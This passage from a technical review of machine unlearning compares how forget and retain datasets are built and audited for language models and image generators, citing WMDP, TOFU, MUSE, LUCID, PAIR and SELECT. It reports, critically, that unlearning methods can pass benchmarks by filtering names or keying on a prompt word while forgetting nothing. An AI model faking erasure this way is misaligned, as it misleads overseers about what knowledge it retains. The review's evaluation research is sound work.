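Every erasure run in ConceptGuard used the paired retain set, so the paper doesn't test whether paired sets work better than other kinds. It does show that pairing isn't enough for these methods with the untuned settings Kale and Harris used. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model could learn to distinguish GPT-3.5's text from GPT-5's, which could make separation look easier than it is. Many of the harmless texts are about defending against the harmful use. The test questions come from the same texts as the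 training data.

### Generic text, neighbours and sentence form

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) directly compared retain sets made of three kinds of neighbour. They erased TOFU's invented authors and, separately, ten prominent real people. If the target is J. K. Rowling, a domain neighbour is another writer, such as Mark Twain. An entity neighbour is someone connected to her, such as the actress Emma Watson. A syntactic neighbour is a question with the same sentence form as one in the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

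To find matching forms automatically, GPT-4o masks the names, dates and organisations in each question. A program then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one masked question into the other, known as the Levenshtein distance, and computes

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\text{Lev}(s_1',\,s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,\,|s_2'|)}$$

where s′ is the masked question and |s′| is its length. "In what year did the SHIP sink?" and "In what year did the SHIP burn?" have 31 characters each and differ by four edits, so their similarity is 1 − 4/31, or about 0.87. The procedure groups similar forget questions, keeps groups of at least three, and fills their masked forms with people who appear in none of the other sets. Chang and Lee kept only questions that the target model could answer.

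The syntactic neighbours lost the most during erasure. As a retain set, they protected other questions of the same form best, and protected the rest at least as well as the other two kinds did. Chang and Lee conclude that sentence form may matter more than subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reached a similar conclusion about erased knowledge that came back after later training on harmless data. The main trigger was data with a similar sentence form, even if it was about a different subject.

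SUITE's results agree only in part. With the plain training set, which has no same-form questions, four of the six methods lost a larger share of their accuracy on same-form questions than on the distant subjects of tiers 6 to 15. But all six lost the largest share on tier 0. This may be because the neighbours are defined differently. Emma Watson is a different person from J. K. Rowling, whereas tier 0 is about the same shuttle as the disaster. Sharing a form may therefore matter more than having a loosely related subject, but less than sharing an object. The effect of form may also be specific to forget sets made of short, repetitive questions, since WMDP's research papers have no question template for a model to overlearn.

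Other tests found that the choice of neighbours made little difference on average. *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced a retain set of constructed neighbours with generic Wikipedia text and kept the forget set the same. The score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. *GONE* (2026) replaced 80% of the neighbours with random entities more than five links away. The score for preserving nearby facts went from 0.882 to 0.894. The score on multi-step questions about the target rose more, from 0.223 to 0.355, so the neighbours had some influence on how far the forgetting spread. The method in *GONE* gives neighbours different weights, which may make it less sensitive than most to poorly chosen ones.

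If random entities work almost as well, careful selection may often be unnecessary. But selection already takes little effort for famous subjects. For real people, Chang and Lee took entity neighbours from pairs of Wikipedia pages that link to each other. *Opt-Out* (2024) also used Wikipedia, and its dataset has 144 neighbours for 20 targets, with 90,954 retain examples and 15,651 forget examples. For private people, a company would need another source to identify their neighbours. *CURaTE* (2026) avoids a retain set, partly because collecting enough good examples can delay a response to an urgent request.

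Links between pages also miss the knowledge that was damaged most in SUITE. If the request were to erase only the sinking of the *Vasa*, the links would lead to Gustavus Adolphus and Stockholm, but the facts most at risk would be those about the ship's construction and salvage, which are on the same page as the sinking.

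## Audits: how anyone can tell that a dataset is good

A program that writes a new forget set for every concept needs an automatic check, because nobody will read thousands of sentences each time. The most direct check is to erase the concept and test the model, but this is slow because a fair comparison requires tuning the erasure method for each forget set. Researchers also use faster checks that score the text itself, mostly for diversity and relevance. These scores are useful only if they predict how well the erasure will work.

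### Diversity and the textbook ablation

Zhu and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with all the others and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\{x_j : j\neq i\}\big)$$

A high score means the texts repeat each other's wording. It doesn't measure whether differently worded sentences state the same fact, and adding off-topic texts can improve the score.

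To test whether diversity matters, Zhu and colleagues removed the steps of their textbook outline one after another, until GPT-4o-mini simply wrote 5,000 chapters about the domain. Each table cell gives Self-BLEU, then the average unlearning utility.

| Version of the textbook | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full outline | 0.758 / 17.83 | 0.811 / 17.33 | 0.778 / 28.05 |
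| No bullet points | 0.880 / 13.50 | 0.880 / 17.38 | not tested |
| No bullet points or reader levels | 0.899 / 12.71 | 0.903 / 17.80 | not tested |
| No outline | 0.930 / 14.17 | 0.930 / 16.93 | 0.913 / 21.67 |

The text became more repetitive at every step, but only biosecurity and Harry Potter showed a clear drop in utility. Even in biosecurity, the most repetitive version did better than the two before it.

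The biosecurity average also combines opposite results from different erasure methods. With RMU, removing the whole outline raised utility from 22.4 to 26.8 on Mistral and from 15.5 to 20.3 on Llama 3. With representation rerouting on Llama 3, utility fell from 21.4 to 5.0, which accounts for about three quarters of the net drop. RMU may have benefited less from variety because it trained on far fewer passages per run than the other methods. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either, because removing the reader levels also removes the chapters for children.

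Xu and colleagues prefer a measure called remote-clique, which is the average distance between the texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It can detect that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, but irrelevant text still raises the score. BiForget's stopping rule also uses nearly the same quantity. Xu and colleagues chose BiForget's sample sizes by increasing them until remote-clique levelled off, so BiForget's high scores on this measure are partly a product of that tuning.

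### Relevance by distance and by vote

To measure relevance, Xu and colleagues sample 1,000 texts from a forget set, keep the nearest (200 in their plots) and average their embeddings. They then use t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and measure how far this average lies from the domain's keyword. The last column below averages their erasure results for RMU, ELM and OBLIVIATE on Llama 3. Before erasure, Llama 3 scored 71.1% on biosecurity and 47.2% on cybersecurity.

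| Domain | Forget set | Distance to keyword (lower is better) | Remote-clique (higher is better) | Accuracy after erasure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | WMDP's official set | 44.40 | 0.137 | 30.9% |
| | Textbook | 29.71 | 0.153 | 50.8% |
| | Keyword | 44.07 | 0.181 | 66.1% |
| | Filtered | 37.00 | 0.337 | 62.1% |
| | BiForget | 19.86 | 0.363 | 26.8% |
| Cybersecurity | WMDP's official set | 9.00 | 0.169 | 26.4% |
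| | Textbook | 63.43 | 0.161 | 33.5% |
| | Keyword | 84.30 | 0.202 | 38.4% |
| | Filtered | 57.07 | 0.271 | 41.6% |
| | BiForget | 49.37 | 0.324 | 29.7% |

In cybersecurity, the two sets closest to the keyword also caused the most forgetting. In biosecurity, WMDP's papers were the farthest from the keyword and the least varied, yet they caused far more forgetting than the textbook, keyword and filtered sets. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between relevance and forgetting is 0.4 for biosecurity and 0.7 for cybersecurity. The correlation between diversity and forgetting is 0.1 for biosecurity and −0.2 for cybersecurity. With only five sets per domain, chance could easily produce any of these values. The erasure settings may also have favoured some sets, as the conflicting results for the textbook suggest.

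The domain keyword is a poor reference point for measuring the relevance of technical text. A paper on how a virus enters cells may never use the word "biosecurity". BiForget's prompts include the domain's name, and the answers tend to repeat it. The villain's speech in its biosecurity set contains no real biology but uses the word twice in one sentence. By the same measure, where lower scores mean more relevant, the Harry Potter novels (36.44) are less relevant to Harry Potter than BiForget's text about them (14.94).

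The map also exaggerates differences. In the original embeddings, the cosine similarity to the cybersecurity keyword is 0.80 for WMDP's set, 0.76 for BiForget and 0.72 for the textbook. The order is the same as on the map, but the sevenfold gap between WMDP's set and the textbook almost disappears. The measure also uses only the nearest texts, so most of a set could be off topic without affecting its score.

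Zhu and colleagues instead had two language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL, vote on relevance. The models compared 5,000 textbook samples with samples from each rival set, cut to 200 words, and picked the more relevant one. In cybersecurity, Llama picked the textbook over both WMDP's set and the keyword set more often than not, while Qwen more often picked each of those over the textbook. The distance measure differs from both, ranking WMDP's set first, the textbook second and the keyword set last.

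The erasure results don't settle which ranking is right. Llama's votes fit the average utilities that Zhu and colleagues found, but the textbook's lead over WMDP's set in those averages came from a single pairing. The distances fit the later results, in which WMDP's set beat the textbook and the textbook beat the keyword set with all three methods. In biosecurity, both graders and the distance measure ranked the textbook above WMDP's papers, but the papers mostly did better in both teams' erasure results.

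A grader that compares single passages also can't notice that a set repeats itself or lacks a whole subfield.

### Consistency and spot checks

When the target model writes its own forget set, repeated sampling can help separate memories from guesses. *CONFS* asks the same question several times. The method in *From Anchors to Supervision* instead counts how often a name or event v turns up in N answers about the target:

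$$s(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[v\in\text{Entities}(y_i)\big]$$

Here y_i is the i-th answer, and the method keeps v if the score reaches a threshold. If Gustavus Adolphus appears in nine of ten answers about the *Vasa* and the salvage appears in one, the method keeps the king and probably drops the salvage. But the model may have learned about the salvage and still rarely include it in an answer, so the score measures prominence as much as memory. An error that the model repeats in every answer also gets the highest score.

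Checking the facts for correctness did not clearly help in that paper's comparison of four generators on famous people. With three of the four erasure methods, the two generators without a correctness check caused the most forgetting. With two of those three methods, these generators also did more damage to neighbouring facts. The generators differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the check's effect.

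Human spot checks catch errors that a model would repeat, but a small sample leaves the error rate uncertain. If a reviewer reads 100 random items and finds no mistakes, up to 3% of the set could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Reading a sample also can't reveal what is missing from the set. A reviewer could approve every sentence of the *Vasa* forget set without noticing that none mentions the salvage.

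### What the erasure result can and can't reveal

A good erasure result doesn't guarantee a good dataset. Pal and colleagues' tests on random subsets suggest that benchmark scores would barely change if 95% of WMDP's forget text were missing. A bad result is just as ambiguous, because the erasure settings may be at fault.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tried to predict the damage before any erasure. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects, made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and erased every set from two models with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on other subjects. They then trained regression models to predict the ratio

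$$\rho=\frac{\log\big(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

where PPL is perplexity, f is the forget set and e is a set of passages the model should keep. A ratio of 0 means no damage to e, and 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The average rises above correspond to about 0.8 for the same subject and 0.5 for other subjects.

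The strongest predictor of damage was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, with less damage when they were farther apart. Features of the forget set alone were weaker predictors, so the same forget set can be safe for one user and harmful for another who needs a neighbouring subject. One of these weaker predictors was how similar the passages within a forget set were. Greater similarity went with more damage, whereas Patil and colleagues had linked damage to variety.

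How well the predictions work is unclear. Su and colleagues report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 with gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 with UNDIAL for subjects left out of the regression's training. But their control experiment, which they describe as using the same protocol, gives 0.54 and 0.59 for these methods on Llama 3.1. The approach also needs dozens of erasures as training data for each model and method, and it predicts only over-forgetting, so a forget set that omits half of the concept could pass.

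### LUCID and the facts in both sets

Coverage is easier to check when the source text is available. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, introduce LUCID, a program that writes test questions from a forget set and a retain set. They applied it to MUSE, which tests knowledge of each of its two forget sets with only 100 questions. LUCID works in three steps:

1. **Build two knowledge graphs.** A program works out what pronouns refer to, and a small extraction model turns each passage into triplets, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts). This produced 24,763 facts from the news articles to be forgotten and 41,123 from the Harry Potter novels.
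2. **Remove shared facts.** LUCID drops every triplet from the forget graph that also occurs in the retain graph. This removed 31.7% of the news facts and 33.7% of the book facts.
3. **Write questions.** The language model DeepSeek-V3 receives each remaining fact with its source passage and writes about four questions. The result was 69,609 test cases for news and 111,855 for books.

The graphs also show that MUSE's own questions cover only 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the Harry Potter facts, even when a fact counts as covered if both of its names appear in the questions. Most of the covered Harry Potter facts were also in the retain set, so the model was supposed to keep them. Removing these shared facts reduced the number of covered Harry Potter facts from 2,922 to 473.

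Jiang and colleagues tested unlearned models on news with and without shared facts. Including these facts raised the ROUGE score, which measures how much of the reference answer a model reproduces, by 19.7% to 26.1%, depending on the erasure method. It also raised an entailment score, for which another model judges whether the answers agree in meaning, by 32.4% to 35.2%. Higher scores mean that the model still gives more of the answers, so shared facts make erasure look less complete than it is, although Jiang and colleagues at one point describe the effect as overstating the success of unlearning.

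Removing the shared facts left 45% fewer questions, which explains part of the 71% to 73% fall in the number of fully reproduced answers. For one method, the share of questions with a fully reproduced answer fell from 14.4% to 7.0%, so the shared facts had roughly doubled its apparent failure rate.

LUCID's larger test makes the erasure methods look much less effective than MUSE's own questions do. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the number of news answers that passed the entailment check fell from 19 to 3 on MUSE's questions, but only from 23,605 to 21,650 on LUCID's. Some of those 21,650 answers may be guesses or general knowledge. Testing a model retrained without the articles would show how many, but Jiang and colleagues give no LUCID results for such a model.

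Extraction errors also carry over into the questions. In a manual check of 100 passages from each source, only 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate, although 91% of the generated answers for news and 84% for books matched their passages. Exact matching in the second step misses a shared fact if the two texts use different names for the same person.

The overlap between the forget and retain sets is a problem for training as well as testing, because the forget loss trains the model to lose a shared fact while the retain loss trains it to keep that fact. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) attributes its method's modest drop in retained knowledge on MUSE to words and names that occur in both sets.

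*RapidUn* measures overlap by comparing embeddings instead of matching exact facts. It finds the most similar forget item for each retain item and averages these similarities. As the average rose from 0.20 to 0.75, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 45.2 to 48.5 with a baseline method and only from 44.4 to 45.1 with the paper's own. But similarity doesn't distinguish a retain item that contradicts the forget set from a useful neighbour. For example, a retain sentence about the sinking of the *Mary Rose* is included because it resembles a forget sentence about the *Vasa*.

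### Whether the benchmarks measure erasure

All of these comparisons are valid only if the final test can detect successful erasure. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress and can be misleading. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions. A method can do well on such tests by learning to distinguish the two kinds of question.

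They demonstrated this on TOFU with a filter that searches for the names of authors in the forget set and replaces the output with an apology if it finds one. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions, although the model had forgotten nothing. A more elaborate method used a classifier to recognise WMDP questions. The classifier relied on the word "college" in the test's standard introduction, because the retain questions came from subjects such as college biology. Without the introduction, it did worse than chance.

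Thaker and colleagues exposed failures of erasure by making small changes to benchmark questions. When they replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", accuracy fell by 28% in a model erased with RMU, while it generally rose in the original model. When they combined a question about a forgotten TOFU author with one about a retained author, one method refused to answer either question and another answered both.

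This matters for comparing datasets because a forget set can score well by training a model to fail on certain words. Thaker and colleagues recommend hidden test questions in several formats, and forget data that allows the unlearned model to be compared with one retrained without that data. They would also reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and call the removal of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". This definition would be clearer but would leave much of concept erasure without a benchmark.

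Later work addresses parts of the criticism. *BLUR* (2025) adds combined forget and retain questions to existing benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests the metrics themselves, using models known to have been trained on the TOFU facts and models known not to have been. A faithful metric separates the two groups, and a robust one stays stable when someone compresses the model or briefly retrains it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends this testing to 20 metrics, with 30 models in each group and 150 unlearned ones, and ranks its own new metric first.

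These replies make it easier to choose a metric, but both tests of metrics use TOFU and a model with a billion parameters. A matching pair for a concept such as biosecurity is harder to make, because someone has to train a model from scratch without the relevant documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Even a faithful metric doesn't help if the questions cover only half of the concept.

### When one model family writes, tests and judges

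Suppose a language model gives 1682 as the year the *Vasa* sank, when the correct year is 1628. The same model writes a forget set with the wrong date, writes a test question with 1682 as the reference answer, and judges the erased model's reply. The erased model answers 1628, which shows that it retains the correct date, but the judge records the date as forgotten. The forget set, the reference answer and the verdict are consistent with each other because they all rely on the same error.

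Shared omissions and a shared style cause the same problem. If the same model phrases the forget items and the test questions, the target model can pass by failing only on questions phrased that way, so SUITE uses a different model for each.

Such biases appear in ordinary benchmarks. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write translation tests and grade the answers. Each model favoured itself both as test writer and as judge, and the two biases together led every model to rank itself first. Telling the models to write varied tests didn't remove the bias, because each model's texts still resembled one another. *Silencer* (2025) also finds that models favour themselves when they write benchmarks, for several reasons besides a judge's preference for its own text.

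*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a less obvious version of this bias, in which the judge scores text it didn't write. When one model writes the training data for a second, a judge related to the first model gives the second a higher score than an equally capable unrelated judge would. Erasure could reverse this bias, because the second model learns to avoid the first model's text instead of imitating it. None of these papers tests that case.

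Erasure studies don't always treat it as a problem when the training grader and the auditor come from the same model family. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), GPT-5.4-nano scores a model's answers during erasure and GPT-5.6-luna audits them afterwards. The paper calls the audit independent of the training reward. The two models differ, as do their instructions, but both belong to OpenAI's GPT-5 series and may miss the same errors.

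The 2025 textbook experiments are less circular because GPT-4o-mini wrote the forget sets, experts wrote the WMDP questions, and the relevance graders came from other companies. LUCID also limits the problem, by basing each question on a source passage rather than on DeepSeek's memory, but this requires already having the text. For a concept known only by name, using models from three different companies as generator, test writer and judge would avoid a shared style, but all three may have learned from much the same web pages and so may miss the same obscure facts.

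## Experiments on image generators

Image generators make it easier to keep one model's errors out of the data, the test and the verdict. A prompt such as "a photo of a cat" usually names the whole concept, the target model can generate its own training images from that prompt, and a separately trained classifier can check each image for a cat. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022. It turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by the prompt.

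Some erasure methods need no ready-made images. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) needs only a prompt c that names the concept. The original model predicts the noise in an unfinished image z twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅. The edited model then learns to predict

$$\epsilon^*(z,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(z,c)-\epsilon^*(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

where ε* is the original model's prediction and η sets the strength. If the original model predicts 0.5 for some value with the prompt and 0.3 without it, and η is 1, the edited model learns to predict 0.1, which moves it away from the concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips training and calculates new parameters directly from the concept's name. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) timed both methods in *Erasing More Than Intended?* and found that UCE took about four seconds per concept and ESD took 53 minutes.

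### A pipeline that makes its own image pairs

An empty prompt doesn't tell the model what to draw instead of the erased concept, so the people and the background may change too. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) pair each unwanted image with an edited copy that lacks only the concept. The unwanted images are the forget set and the copies are the retain set. Their method, PAIR, uses ESD's formula but replaces the empty prompt with the edited copy and its caption. These are the times for erasing nudity on one A6000 GPU:

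| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Draw 1,100 candidate images with the target model | 31.9 |
| Drop the 27 images in which a classifier finds no nudity | 8.3 |
| Edit the remaining images to clothe the people | 37.2 |
| Drop the 73 pairs whose two images differ most in structure | 6.0 |
| Estimate which parameters matter most for the concept | 17.1 |
| Fine-tune the model | 7.3 |

Building the data took 83 minutes and the erasure took 24, or 1.8 GPU-hours in total. The share of test images with nudity fell from 51.0% to 2.7% with PAIR, compared with 8.0% for ESD. All the reported rates are multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests that there were about 300 test images and that about eight still showed nudity after PAIR. The classifier that filtered the training images also scored these results, but a different detector also found less nudity with PAIR (1.3%) than with ESD (3.0%).

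The pairs mainly improved forgetting. Kim, Cha and colleagues replaced ESD's objective with the paired one in three training set-ups, which lowered the failure rate by 1.3 to 7.7 percentage points. A score for how well the original picture's structure was preserved rose by less than half a point in two set-ups and fell by 1.3 points in the third. Matching the forget and retain questions in SUITE, the language-model dataset, also improved forgetting but not retention.

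If GPU time scaled linearly with the number of concepts, 1,000 concepts would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, or 75 days on a single GPU. Building the data would take 58 of those days.

The real figure could be lower, because 1,000 pairs may be more than necessary. The failure rate was 6.7% with 100 pairs, 3.3% with 500 and 2.3% with 10,000. With 100 pairs per concept, 1,000 concepts would take about 12 days if the time for data and parameter estimates shrinks in proportion. The pairs needn't be perfect either, since replacing a quarter of them with faulty ones, such as pairs in the wrong order, raised the failure rate only from 2.7% to 3.3%.

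But the GPU time doesn't include the work of finding a classifier that recognises each concept and deciding what the edited copy should show. PAIR clothes people, gives paintings a generic style and cuts objects out of the scene. Concepts erased together may also interfere with each other. When Kim, Cha and colleagues erased nudity and Van Gogh's style together, the failure rate rose from 2.7% to 3.7% for nudity and from 1.0% to 2.5% for the style. They erased 50 art styles on another benchmark, but one at a time. Newer models may be harder too, since PAIR left nudity in 12.0% of images from SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion.

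Naming the concept with one word works less well in image generators built on language models, such as Janus-Pro, which produces a picture as a sequence of tokens that stand for small patches. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *EAR* that using ESD to erase "nudity" from Janus-Pro had no effect on prompts that contained "naked". They therefore had three language models (Kimi, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7) fill in templates to produce pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one with a replacement. They generated pictures from the prompts and used image classifiers to remove pairs if the first picture lacked the concept or the second still contained it. They removed churches, Van Gogh's style and nudity at an average rate of 79% using these pairs and a training method adapted to patches.

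### Side effects on related concepts

The Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) dataset, introduced in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), lists related concepts without using a language model. It groups 79 everyday objects under 11 parent classes, such as "vehicle" and "food", and varies each object by size, colour and material. Each attribute has three values and can also be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Erasing "car" should also erase "small red car" but leave "red bus" alone. Because every object uses the same template, some prompts describe implausible objects, such as a small blue metallic pizza.

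Saha and colleagues tested six erasure methods. For prompts that the erasure should have covered, a classifier still found the concept in 23% to 34% of images, down from 93%. For prompts that it should have left alone, the share of correct images fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and the largest drops were for the concepts closest to the target.

Erasing a parent class often had almost no effect on its members. After models were made to forget "vehicle", prompts such as "a red car" still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images, compared with 96% before. This is a failure only if the request covers every kind of vehicle, as SEE assumes. Erasure also made attributes appear on the wrong objects more often. For example, if a prompt asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model that has lost "couch" may draw a blue plant. The classifier found such misplaced attributes in 35% of images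 before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards.

The neighbouring concepts in EraseBench, the benchmark by Amara and colleagues, are more natural. A language model proposed paraphrases and similar concepts for each target, and people removed any that image generators couldn't draw well. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested animal after each method erased "cat". With all the methods, the generators still drew houses and hot air balloons correctly every time.

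| Method | Cat (should fail) | Kitten (should fail) | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 84% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 75% | 94% | 42% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 69% | 90% | 68% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 12% | 27% | 15% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 69% | 86% | 45% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 74% | 99% | 77% |

Receler removed kittens but also most wild cats, which should have been kept. AdvUnlearn kept tigers but failed to remove kittens. A test with only cats and houses would have missed both errors.

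Amara and colleagues also tried to protect the neighbours by adding them to the retain set one at a time. The pictures of those animals improved, without regaining their original quality, and cats gradually reappeared. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house and a boat, didn't prevent the distortions. The evidence for the trade-off between protecting the neighbours and erasing cats is a set of sample images. SUITE found no such trade-off in language models with its best method, which kept more of the nearest facts and forgot the target at least as well. The results may differ because cats and tigers share most of their visual features, whereas the year a shuttle first flew and the cause of its loss are separate facts.

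### Choosing a substitute concept

Many methods train the model to treat the target as if the prompt had named a different concept, called an anchor. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters by erasing ten targets with five types of anchor and keeping everything else the same. Anchors that overlapped with the target left too much of it in place. Unrelated anchors removed more of the target but did the most damage to other concepts. The best average trade-off came from "siblings", which belong to the same parent category as the target but lack its defining features. For a corgi, a sibling could be another breed of dog.

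How much the choice matters also depends on the target. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the target after erasure with a method called SPEED.

| Target | Empty prompt | General word, such as "sky" | SELECT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 85.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Dog | 97.5% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| Corgi | 17.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Pig | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Watermelon | 15.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
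| Average of nine targets | 45.9% | 35.6% | 0.5% |

All three substitutes worked for erasing a pig, but only SELECT's choice worked for a cat or a dog. Neighbouring concepts were recognised about equally well with all three, at 91% to 93%. SELECT also changes the retain set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the substitute, but extra retain concepts are unlikely to explain stronger forgetting.

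SELECT picks the substitute automatically. A language model, DeepSeek, first proposes siblings. SELECT then checks whether a candidate a brings to mind the same words as the target t. For blood, these words might be "red", "wound" and "stain". BERT, a model that predicts missing words, fills the gap in sentences such as "[concept] often appears with ___", and SELECT computes

$$U(a,t)=\frac{S(a)}{S(t)}$$

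where S is the average probability of the associated words when the sentence names that concept. If it is 0.04 for blood and 0.01 for a candidate, U is 0.25. SELECT keeps the candidates with the lowest values and ranks them by how naturally they fit into prompts written for the target:

$$\text{CoS}(a,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{PPL}(p_i)}{\text{PPL}(p_i^{\,t\to a})}$$

PPL is a language model's perplexity, p_i is one of n prompts, and the arrow means that the candidate replaces the target. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the substitute, and the next best are added to the retain set. None of this requires a trial erasure, so it adds little computation per concept.

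These results seem to conflict with those of Amara and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from substitutes. But they tried "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, which are categories that include the target rather than siblings in SELECT's sense. SELECT also put neighbours in the retain set without the target returning. Its filter for shared associations may have prevented that, but Amara and colleagues did not test SPEED, so the cause is unclear.

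### Longer lists

In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) erased 64 concepts from one model: 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four pornography terms. The objects came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the celebrities came from the list of people a face-recognition program can identify. The team used only concepts that Stable Diffusion could draw and a classifier could recognise. A language model grouped the concepts under parent concepts such as "bird" and "person", and each group shared one small set of trainable parameters.

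The table shows how often classifiers recognised the erased concepts and another 100 celebrities and 100 objects that the model should have kept.

| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Retained celebrities | Retained objects | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (one version) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 2,166 |
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 218 |
| SPM | 10.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 20 |
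| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 20 |
| Concept hierarchy | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 18 |

ESD erases one concept at a time, and after it had erased the whole list, the model could draw hardly any celebrities. The hierarchy method took 18 minutes to train, or about 17 seconds per concept, not counting the time to make the training images. A linear estimate from PAIR could therefore be far too high for the erasure step. UCE took 218 minutes for the list, or more than three minutes per concept, while Amara and colleagues measured four seconds for a single concept. The set-ups differed, but the gap is a reason not to extrapolate from one concept.

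A long list can also damage the parent concept. When Tu and colleagues erased 30 concepts under "person" or "bird", MACE and SPM could no longer draw coherent pictures of the parent. To prevent this, their method adds a trainable term to some of the model's layers. For an input h, such a layer outputs

$$Wh+ABh$$

where W is the original weight matrix. They choose B so that Bh is close to zero when h represents the parent concept, then freeze B and train only A. Whatever values A takes, the added term hardly changes the output for "person". A final step merges the groups' changes into one set of weights, which makes the protection less exact.

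This constraint did more to preserve other concepts than the grouping did. Going back to separate parameters for each concept increased their size from 7.1 to 28.5 megabytes but lowered accuracy on retained concepts only from 72.9% to 72.5%. Removing the constraint as well lowered it to 67.8%.

Other lists have been somewhat longer. *ACE* (2025) credits MACE with extending erasure to 100 concepts, and warns that fast methods such as UCE can leave traces when they remove many at once. Zhang and colleagues tested SELECT on 200 celebrities and, separately, on the styles of 200 artists from an existing database. They split each set into a group to erase and a group to keep. According to them, the method in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (2026) needs no substitute chosen in advance.

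SELECT's advantage shrank on the celebrity list. With SPEED, replacing the erased celebrities with SELECT's substitutes rather than "a person" reduced recognition of them from 24.2% to 12.7%. With MACE, it reduced recognition from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the retained celebrities also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%. Because SELECT handles each target separately, a sibling selected for protection for one celebrity may be another target on the list. To avoid such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues replaced the automatic retain sets with a fixed list of 100 people.

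Whether variants are erased together or one at a time may also matter. Saha and colleagues tried to remove an object completely by erasing all 63 of its variants in SEE, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, after which some models still generated couches and teddy bears. But at 63 edits per object, a list of 1,000 objects would need 63,000 edits.

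### What applies to language models

Erasure also damages knowledge close to the target in language models, and SUITE's graded retain tiers measure this damage with facts instead of animals. Conflicts within a long list of targets should arise in language models too. If a model must forget both Gustavus Adolphus and the *Vasa*, a program that builds each dataset separately may put the king in the ship's retain set. Comparing every retain set with the full list of targets before training would catch the obvious cases.

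SELECT chooses substitutes using only text models, so a similar procedure could work for language models. Eldan and Russinovich did something similar when they replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball". But while a picture of another dog breed is harmless, a language model that learns to replace 1628 with another year will state a falsehood about the *Vasa*.

The quick automatic checks are much harder to transfer to text. Almost any picture of a cat shows what must be erased from the model, so a thousand images from one prompt can make a good forget set. But a sentence about the *Vasa* usually states only one or two facts, and a thousand sentences from one prompt may keep repeating them. A classifier that checks each sentence's topic would not detect the missing facts. A test of the erased model also has to cover several question formats and languages.

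## How concepts are chosen, and whether the choice can be automated

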